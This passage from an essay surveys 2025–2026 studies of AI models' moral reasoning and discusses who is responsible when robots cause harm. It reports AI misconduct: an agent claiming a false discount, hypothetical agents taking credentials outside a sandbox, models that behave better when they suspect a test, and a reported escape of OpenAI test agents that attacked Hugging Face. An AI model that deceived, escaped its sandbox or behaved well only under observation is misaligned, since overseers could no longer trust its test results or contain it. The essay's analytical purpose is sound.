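For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues therefore wrote 12 new cases that included irrelevant details but no such words, and added answers from professional philosophers. The 586 assessors judged three of the six models significantly worse than lay people at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, winning about 41% of comparisons (β = −0.35). Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighing the features. None of the models differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

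The philosophers did no better than lay people on any task. Perhaps lay people reason about such cases as well as experts do, or perhaps the assessors could not recognise expertise. If they could not, the assessors' preferences are also weak evidence about the models.

The experiment also can't show that irrelevant detail caused the drop, because the new cases differed from the old ones in several ways at once. And the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case, so they compared the models with better answers than a typical person would give.

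*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores answers against written criteria instead of assessors' preferences. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases, at least 20 for each. In one case, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal as a sign of affection, and someone asks whether to eat it anyway. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending reporting rules. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would ruin an answer, to +3, for something essential. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

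Chiu and colleagues applied the criteria to the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about logical process, which assess how well a model relates conflicting considerations. (The paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%, but these do not match the scores it lists for individual models.) In a case about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect students' over-reliance on the tutor with worse results in their next tournaments. The high score for avoiding harm is less impressive because a model can avoid harmful advice by saying very little.

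Models that were good at mathematics or programming were not noticeably better on MoReBench. When told to reason within a particular moral theory, models satisfied about 65% of the criteria for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, but 58% for virtue ethics and 57% for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that would benefit each party.

Nobody had established how well a good human answer would score, so it is hard to tell whether scores in the 60s and 70s for complete answers are mediocre. The paper's check of its criteria gives a hint. The researchers asked two groups of experts to write high-quality analyses of 30 cases, each about 500 words long and defending opposite conclusions. These averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1. The models and the experts did not write under the same conditions, but since good experts fell so far short of a perfect score, a model's falling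 short is little evidence that it reasons badly.

### What the 2026 studies overtake

Research suggests that irrelevant circumstances, such as the smell of cinnamon rolls or the noise of a lawnmower, can affect how kindly people behave. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested for a similar effect in language models by putting short emotional stories, about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. When one answer was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, the unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B almost 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose it. Unpleasant stories also made Gemma 3 4B far more likely to call other people's everyday conduct wrong.

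The main comparison included three very small models and GPT-4.1. In the hit-and-run type of question, the models had to choose an option immediately, without reasoning first. The results are evidence against using small models for quick moral verdicts, but they provide little evidence about a strong model that can reason before answering.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight stronger models with reasoning switched on. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 cases about relationships, work, institutions and outsiders. The models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first as written and then with distractions added. The distractions included emotional stories from Shaw and colleagues' study, irrelevant details within the case, and unrelated earlier conversations with a user.

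The researchers compared the lists each model made with and without distractions by converting each feature into a series of numbers that represents its meaning. Similarity between such series runs from −1 to 1. Any two lists of moral features have something in common, so the researchers used the similarity between lists for unrelated cases as a baseline, which averaged 0.61. For every model, the lists made with and without distractions had an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed but had little effect on what the lists were about. A very small model, included as a check, often scored 0.61 or below.

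This is good evidence that distractions did not make strong models lose track of the relevant features, though an average can hide a serious omission. Suppose nine of ten features match at 0.86, but the model omits the tenth, that the patient is a child, and the closest match for it scores only 0.5. The average is still 0.824. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model could get a perfect score by listing the same vague features for every case. They assume, based on other studies, that models identify the right features without distractions.

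In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) returned to MoReBench and had models write lists of criteria, as the philosophers had, instead of answers. On 100 cases, the lists by Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89.0% of the human criteria, weighted by importance. GPT-5.4 captured 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6%. The same models' ordinary answers had scored between 68% and 72%. The models could evidently identify many considerations that they left out when simply asked for an analysis.

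Zhu and Lazar also found that 5,043 of the 11,450 human criteria they checked were too specific by MoReBench's own rules. Some required two things at once, or a particular way of making a point. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and another model reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The small models make these results harder to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B, the kind of model whose judgments a story about a foul smell can distort, captured 81.2% of the human criteria. On the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost level with GPT-5.4. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. They are probably right, but it is probably also true that a long list of general considerations will capture most criteria, and that the rewritten criteria are so easy to meet that they no longer distinguish a good analysis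 from a passable one.

Two findings from 2025 are nevertheless out of date. Irrelevant detail no longer keeps strong models from identifying what matters in a written case, and MoReBench's original scores are no longer good evidence that strong models reason badly about written dilemmas. Neither of the new studies retested MoReBench's finding that models handle some moral theories better than others, so that finding still stands.

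Lazar, who took part in both studies, reasonably concludes that getting models to reason about a single written case is a solved or solvable problem. But his claim that models are better than people, including philosophers, at identifying relevant features goes further than the published results. In the 2025 experiment with philosophers, no model had this advantage, and nobody compared the models with people on MORPH-1K.

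### Video

Whoever writes a case down has already selected what to mention. A robot has only its camera and microphone. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, therefore tested 12 models on frames from first-person videos of daily life, such as somebody mowing a lawn. Human annotators had watched 190 clips and recorded the visible facts, the reasons those facts gave, and the actions those reasons supported. The models had to produce the same three things, and their overall score for a clip was

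R = (Q_A × Q_F × Q_S)^(1/3)

Q_A measures how well the model's proposed actions match the annotators' actions, Q_F measures how well its facts match theirs, and Q_S measures whether it attached the right facts and reasons to each action. The three are multiplied, so a model that proposes sensible actions still scores low if it fails to identify why they are sensible.

The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 0.385. Models were usually better at identifying facts than at finding the full range of reasonable actions. In one clip, the person wearing the camera has picked up a shuttlecock and is holding it out to a nearby player. Qwen3-VL-8B suggested serving it over the net and justified this by describing how rallies go. A care robot with the same weakness might recognise that a thirsty patient needs help to drink, but miss that the nurse is holding out the cup so the patient can practise taking it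 himself.

Several actions may be reasonable in a scene, and the annotators did not list them all, so the scores do not mean that models get such scenes wrong 60% of the time. When three people each proposed one action for 30 of the clips, their match with the annotations averaged 0.257, while the models averaged between 0.281 and 0.386 on the whole set. The conditions differed too much to compare people and models fairly, but a test on which people do this badly cannot show that models lack competence. The test does show that the encouraging results for written cases do not automatically carry over to a robot.

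### Coherence

A model may also handle each case sensibly but set priorities in one that contradict those in the next. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders", each made of seven versions of an outcome that get steadily better. To take an invented example, a ladder might run from a treatment that dulls a patient's chronic pain for an hour to one that cures it. The researchers made each model choose 20 times between every step and each of 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers a new library to the cure should not prefer the one-hour treatment to the library. As the steps improve, then, the model should choose them at least as often as before:

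p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

where p₁ is the share of choices that the lowest step wins against a given alternative, and p₇ the share that the highest step wins.

The best models followed this order in 70% to 80% of comparisons. GLM 4.5 Base, which had not been trained to be an assistant, did so in about 10%. Time to reason helped more than model size. GPT-5.4 rose from 41.3% to 58.6% when it could reason first, but the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 74.3%.

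The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure, and many of the outcomes have little to do with morality. But the failures weren't caused by misunderstanding the ladders, since the models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time. Their priorities became inconsistent only when they weighed a step against something else. If the bedside robot had the same problem, the weight it gave to untreated pain would change depending on what the pain was weighed against, and nobody could predict its choice in a new case from its choices in old ones.

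Lazar suspects that models are more coherent about matters close to their training as assistants. If so, a hospital that tested a model only on typical requests would overestimate its coherence. Lazar's group has not yet tested this explanation.

### From reasoning to conduct

All the tests so far measure what Lazar calls analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons. Practical competence is the disposition to act on those reasons. A person can judge very well what is right and not do it, or do the right thing by instinct and be unable to say why. The purchasing agent that claims a false student discount lacks practical competence, even though it can state the norm of honesty and so has some analytical competence.

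Lazar argues for studying analytical competence first, on the grounds that no list of rules could cover everything a capable agent may encounter. Any rules will need interpretation, and so will any system that monitors the agent from outside. An agent that cannot recognise reasons therefore cannot reliably act on them. Lazar admits that starting with analytical competence is a bet, since few people think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the quickest way to behave better. Kilov and colleagues likewise say that their results on MORPH-1K do not support conclusions about competence in practice.

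Older models could be inconsistent even when they were only stating values and judgments, not acting. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that compared the abstract values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed with their judgments of concrete cases. The values accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in the models' judgments, compared with 17% to 38% in people.

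To test a model's conduct, developers have to give it a task and an opportunity to do it wrongly. MINT Lab mentions an early example from 2021, in which Hendrycks and colleagues steered AI agents away from acts that common-sense morality condemns. Immoral behaviour fell by 39%, and the agents did their tasks as well as before. A developer could also give a model work in a closed-off part of a computer system, called a sandbox, that has deliberate gaps. The test might show, for example, that an old version of the model uses files or login details from outside the sandbox in four scenarios out of ten, and that a new version hardly ever does.

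That would be a large improvement, because an agent that takes a password it was not given does harm however well it can discuss property and trust. But the result would only be about performance, since the new version may stay inside the sandbox because it recognises that nobody gave it permission to leave, or because training has made it avoid anything that looks like an exit. To distinguish these explanations, a tester could have the user authorise the model to open one particular file outside the sandbox. A model that understood permission would open that file and leave the other outside files alone. Such a test also covers only one kind of norm, and an agent that respects every boundary in a computer system can still mislead a customer.

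### When a model suspects a test

Language models sometimes write that a task looks like a test. Lazar expects this awareness to complicate a planned extension of the study in which models refused requests for help against clearly illegitimate regimes. Any test of conduct has this problem, because its results help predict how a model will behave elsewhere only if the model would behave the same way in a task it did not take to be a test.

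A nurse may clean her hands more carefully while an inspector is on the ward. If inspectors only see her when she knows they are there, their records describe how she behaves under inspection. The invented figures below show how far the same problem could mislead someone testing two models that both suspect a test in 95% of test cases but only 10% of real tasks.

| | Violations when it suspects a test | Violations when it does not | Overall rate in tests | Overall rate in real use |
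|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 21% | 2% | 19% |
| Model B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Models A and B look the same in the tests, but in real use A breaks norms more than nine times as often as B. A tester could try to tell them apart by looking only at the cases where the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. In 1,000 cases there would be about 50 of these, with roughly ten violations by A and one by B. But this works only if the model writes down its suspicions whenever it has them, and nobody can be sure that it does.

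A model that often suspects it is being tested does not necessarily resemble model A. It can consider that something might be a test without believing that it is, and it may behave exactly as it would without the suspicion. It could even behave worse, if it assumes that nothing in a test has real consequences. Frequent suspicion therefore removes a reason for confidence in the model, but it is not evidence that the model is bad.

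A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines tests with written cases much less than tests of conduct. A model that lists the relevant features of a dilemma has shown that it can, even if it knows that the answer is being marked, just as a student who passes an exam has shown some knowledge of the subject. This ability is hard to fake, but a model that recognises when it is being observed can easily behave well. As models get better at noticing what matters in a situation, they may also get better at noticing that the situation is artificial.

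Lazar suggests collecting records of real agents' tasks in which something morally relevant is known to have happened, and checking whether a model can find it. Lazar proposes this as a more natural test of moral sensitivity, but the records would also show what the agents did when they had no particular reason to suspect a test.

### Which elements the tests cover

| Element | What the tests support | What remains open |
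|---|---|---|
| Norms | Finding the considerations that matter in a written case | Applying the norms of a particular place without a list of them |
| Vocabulary | Fluent use of moral words | Choosing words that suit the speaker's role |
| Judgment | Recognising clear wrongs | Consistent and accurate blame |
| Decision and action | Sensible recommendations in written cases | Steady priorities, and acting on the recommendations |
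| Communication | Giving plausible reasons | Giving the reasons that actually led to the decision |

None of the tests measures vocabulary directly, but a model could hardly write good criteria for moral analysis without it.

Blame has received less attention than it deserves. MINT Lab describes a study in which GPT-4 and Claude 2, like people, judged harm less permissible when it was the means to a goal than when it was a side effect, and distinguished avoidable harm from inevitable harm. Those distinctions are relevant to blame, but blame depends on more than permissibility. In 2025, Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested blame more directly, using over 10,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Llama 2 blamed the person asking in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared them in 86.9%. Both models are old, and newer ones may agree more.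 But a hospital that wants help in finding out who was responsible for an overdose would need a different test that varied what the nurse knew, intended and could have prevented, and checked whether the model's assignment of blame changed accordingly.

The evidence on communication is mixed as well. Models refuse most requests for help against rules that deserve no obedience, often after acknowledging what is wrong with the rule. Some of their explanations may also misdescribe what led to their choices. MINT Lab reports that Samway and colleagues gave more than 50 models 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences when they explained a choice afterwards.

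A tester can check an explanation by changing the fact it relies on. If a model says it refused the morphine because no doctor had approved the dose, the tester can run the case again with a doctor's approval in the record. If the model still refuses and now cites the patient's breathing, which was the same in both cases, its first explanation was at best incomplete.

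## Who is responsible for a partly competent machine

A model can pass every test a hospital gives it and still harm a patient. People will then ask who was responsible, which can mean four different things. The same question arises when a nurse gives a patient too much morphine because the manufacturer mislabeled the ampoule.

- Causing harm means helping to bring it about. The nurse's injection caused the overdose, and so did the label.
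- Being blamed depends on other people's reactions. The patient's family may blame the nurse because she held the syringe.
- Deserving blame depends on what someone knew, intended and could have prevented. The nurse doesn't deserve it, because she could not have known that the label was wrong.
- Legal liability is a duty to pay for the harm or put it right. The manufacturer may be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution.

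Strict liability is liability without fault, whereas negligence is a failure to take reasonable care and so is closer to deserved blame. Lawyers often claim both in the same suit. According to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, Florida's suit over harm linked to ChatGPT includes claims for negligence, gross negligence and strict liability.

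Robots can cause harm, and people readily blame them. Making a robot liable would compensate nobody, since it owns nothing. It is harder to say whether a robot could deserve blame, and whether the people involved would then deserve less.

### Blame as a way to change conduct

Malle thinks that blaming some robots would make sense. The argument has four steps:

1. People hold one another responsible in order to regulate behaviour. They criticise someone who has broken a norm because they assume or hope that criticism will change what that person does.
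2. Criticism changes most people's behaviour because they are sensitive to it and to the threat of rejection.
3. Engineers could build a robot that responds to criticism without that sensitivity, by taking the critic's reasons into account in its later choices.
4. Blaming such a robot could therefore serve the purpose of blame, even if the robot feels no fear or hurt and has no metaphysical free will.

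Malle expects blame to change a robot's behaviour much faster than a lawsuit could. If a robot did not respond to blame, people would soon stop treating it as a social partner, just as communities exclude people who ignore criticism.

The third step requires a machine that responds to the reasons behind criticism, not just one that adjusts to feedback. A spam filter adjusts when somebody marks a message as wanted, but nobody would call that blaming the filter. Suppose a patient tells a care robot, "You shouldn't have woken me just to ask about breakfast." A robot that responded to the reason would let other patients sleep too, but it would still wake someone whose breathing had slowed. It would also reject bad criticism. If it gave in whenever a patient blamed it for refusing morphine, blame would make it more dangerous. A robot therefore needs fairly good moral judgment before blame can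 improve it.

In many systems, the developer decides whether to change the software in response to a complaint, and one change may affect thousands of machines. A patient who reproaches such a robot is in effect complaining to the company. The first three steps therefore support a good complaints procedure more than they support blaming the robot.

### Whether a machine can deserve blame

Critics of this kind of argument hold that blame needs someone who can deserve it. Blaming an innocent nurse might make the ward check labels more carefully, but it would still be unfair to her. People also blame dead surgeons, whose behaviour can no longer change. Regulating behaviour may explain why people blame one another, but it does not make a particular act of blame fair.

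Malle's theory of blame partly answers whether a robot can deserve blame, because it requires a critic to have grounds for blaming. A critic could apply the same standard to a robot, so criticism of a robot can be accurate or inaccurate. But many philosophers think deserving blame also means that the wrongdoer ought to feel guilty or suffer a penalty, and a machine without feelings can do neither. Malle's argument does not show that a machine could deserve blame in this sense, but it does not depend on that claim.

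Companies are the nearest precedent. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, point out that people treat companies as able to act, intend and deserve blame, although companies do not obviously have all the mental traits that blame is supposed to require. The comparison only partly helps Malle, because when a court fines a company, its owners lose money and its managers can feel ashamed or resign, whereas a fine on a robot would fall entirely on somebody else.

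Stuart and Kneer also suggest that if people blame machines widely enough, the blame will gain moral and legal significance even if it is mistaken. Such blame might well influence juries and legislators. But it does not make a robot guilty, just as a family's blame does not make the innocent nurse guilty, however many people agree with them.

It can therefore be sensible to criticise a machine without thinking that it deserves to suffer, and such criticism does not change anyone else's responsibility. In the 2015 paper, Malle holds the maker liable for a robot that follows its program, and spreads liability more widely once users can program the robot themselves. Malle also suggests that responsibility "might shift fully to the robot" once it makes its own decisions, independent of the direct influence of programs and people. This does not follow from the argument about blame. A hospital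 that chose to put the robot on the ward remains responsible for that choice even if the robot can learn from its mistakes.

### The responsibility gap

If responsibility did pass to a machine that could not deserve blame, nobody would be responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a similar problem in 2004 and called it the responsibility gap. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Blaming them would then be unfair, and there would be nobody else to blame.

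In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this worry to autonomous weapons. He argued that if such a weapon committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer for a decision they did not control, and pointless to punish a machine that cannot suffer. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who can choose what to do but cannot bear full responsibility for it.

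Both arguments require too much foresight for blame. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. A hospital likewise cannot predict every mistake a robot will make, but it can foresee that a robot trained on one ward may make mistakes on another. If a company knows that nobody can predict what its machine will do, it has reason to test the machine longer or keep it away from patients.

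Nobody deserves blame for the remaining harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, just as nobody does when an extraordinary flood destroys a well-built bridge. Strict liability can still provide compensation, but victims may feel that justice has not been done. Stuart and Kneer cite the philosopher John Danaher's term "retribution gap" for cases where no one is a proper target for punishment. Danaher has also raised the concern that such gaps could encourage scapegoating and even vigilantism. A hospital should respond with an honest investigation and changes to its practice, because finding a scapegoat would be another injustice.

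A company might also escape blame that it deserves. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, tested this with 347 people. In their story, a farming company's robot uses a new fertiliser despite a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. The simplest version of the robot has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but none of pollution or human health. A more capable version has those concepts, can hold a conversation and can reason about human minds. The most advanced version also has something like emotions.

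Participants blamed the simplest robot least and did not distinguish significantly between the other two, so adding something like emotions did not increase blame. When the robot was more capable, they also judged the company less reckless and its decision to use a robot less wrong. The company's share of the blame seemed to fall as well, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

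Kneer and Stuart interpret this as a sign that people may transfer blame from companies to sophisticated machines. Another explanation is that the company may deserve more blame when its robot has no concept of pollution, because putting that robot in charge of fertiliser is a worse decision than choosing one that understands the danger. A study could separate these explanations by describing two robots that are equally safe and differ only in how much of a mind they seem to have. Kneer and Stuart's advice to be careful about describing machines in rich mental terms is sensible in either case.

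### California's suit against OpenAI

California argues that the developer is responsible. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

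The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. Its allegations address the knowledge and control that Matthias thought the makers of learning machines would lack. On knowledge, the state says that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task, and had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. On control, it says that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while it experimented, used a flawed testing environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

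The state adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents that OpenAI knew about before the attack help to show that the attack was foreseeable.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's response that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This does not help OpenAI argue that the problem was unforeseeable, since a lab can foresee a problem that every lab has identified, though it may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant. OpenAI also says that since the attack it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

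The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. It can decide this without settling whether an AI agent can deserve blame, because the state's claims concern unfair business practices and public nuisance (conduct that endangers the public). California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, so the suit, like blame in Malle's account, is meant to change future behaviour. Criticising the machines would not have been enough, because even if every agent had learned from the incident, this would not have repaired the testing environment or given OpenAI better monitoring.

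### A norm in the wrong place

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody was obviously reckless. Suppose a nurse on a rehabilitation ward teaches a care robot not to take patients' arms unless they ask, because they need to practise standing up alone. This is a good norm for her ward. The hospital later moves the robot to a surgical ward. One night, a man dizzy from morphine gets out of bed. The robot stands back, and he falls and breaks his hip.

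The robot's inaction contributed to the fall, and the man's family will probably blame the robot. How much blame each person or organisation deserves depends on what they should and could have done. If the maker's manual told hospitals to check the robot's norms whenever they moved it, and this hospital did not, most of the fault lies with the hospital. The nurse taught the robot correctly and had no reason to expect the move. The maker bears some of the fault because, although it gave a clear warning, it could also have made the robot ask for a check whenever it arrived on a new ward. Criticising the robot is worthwhile if it can learn from the fall, but this doesn't reduce anyone else's share of the blame.

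The division changes if the accident happened because the robot lacked a particular element of moral competence.

| Missing element | What went wrong | Who is more at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | The robot stored the norm without the ward it applied to | The maker if the software could not record the ward, or the nurse if she skipped that step |
| Vocabulary | A surgical nurse called the man "a falls risk", and the robot did not understand | The maker if the term is standard, or the hospital if it is local slang |
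| Judgment | He had nearly fallen the night before, and the robot did not notice that anything was wrong | The maker if it had promised that the robot would detect this, otherwise the hospital for relying on it |
| Decision and action | The robot had norms about both safety and independence, but gave independence too much weight | Whoever set or approved the weights |
| Communication | The robot registered doubt about the norm but had no way to ask anyone | The maker for leaving out a way to ask, and the hospital if it knew this and left the robot alone at night |

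Small changes in the facts can again change who is at fault. If the robot had asked for help and the night staff had ignored it, they would seem to be at fault. But if the robot had already raised forty false alarms that evening, much of the fault would again lie with the maker, or with a hospital that knew about the alarms and did nothing.

A robot with none of the five elements of moral competence cannot use the criticism "you should have taken his arm", but one with all five could learn a good deal from it. As a robot becomes more competent, its makers and owners have less reason to specify each action in advance, but they remain responsible for choosing, testing and supervising it. The injured man should not have to wait for anyone to decide who is responsible. The law could make the hospital pay for his care first and let it recover the money from the maker if the maker was at fault.

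### When good moral talk earns too much trust

Suppose the robot on the surgical ward had talked very well, comforting the man after his operation, apologising for a late meal and explaining why it could not give him more morphine. Nothing it said would have been evidence that it could recognise a dizzy patient or knew the ward's norms. But he might reasonably have concluded that a robot so thoughtful about his welfare would catch him if he stumbled.

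People infer moral competence from moral talk, both in machines and in one another. This is somewhat justified with humans, because someone who talks perceptively about other people's needs has usually spent years noticing them. But engineers can give a robot a language model without any comparable experience. Moral talk is now one of the easiest elements of moral competence to build, so it is a poor guide to whether a machine has the others.

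Malle proposes that the robot state its general limits and its specific problems, so that users misjudge it less and can help. Specific statements are more useful. "I don't know whether you can stand safely, so please stay in bed while I call a nurse" might have prevented the broken hip. But a robot can say this only if it detects its own uncertainty, and the robot in this case applied the wrong norm without any sign of uncertainty. Statements about its general limits would have to come from the maker's tests. For example, the robot could tell users that it has never worked with patients who have just had surgery.

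General warnings have their own weaknesses. Patients will stop listening to a warning they hear every morning, and a confused patient may not understand it. A robot that speaks modestly about its limits may seem wiser, and so gain more of the trust that the warning was meant to reduce. A company could also use the warning to blame the patient for relying on the robot.

The hospital should therefore plan around the robot's limits. If tests show that the robot can't recognise when a patient is about to fall, a nurse or a bed alarm should do that job, whatever the robot has told the patient. The maker should give the hospital separate test results for each element of moral competence, so that nobody has to infer how well the robot judges from how well it talks. A maker that sells a robot that talks very well about morality but has poor judgment can foresee that patients will trust the robot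 too much, and the maker shares the blame when they do.
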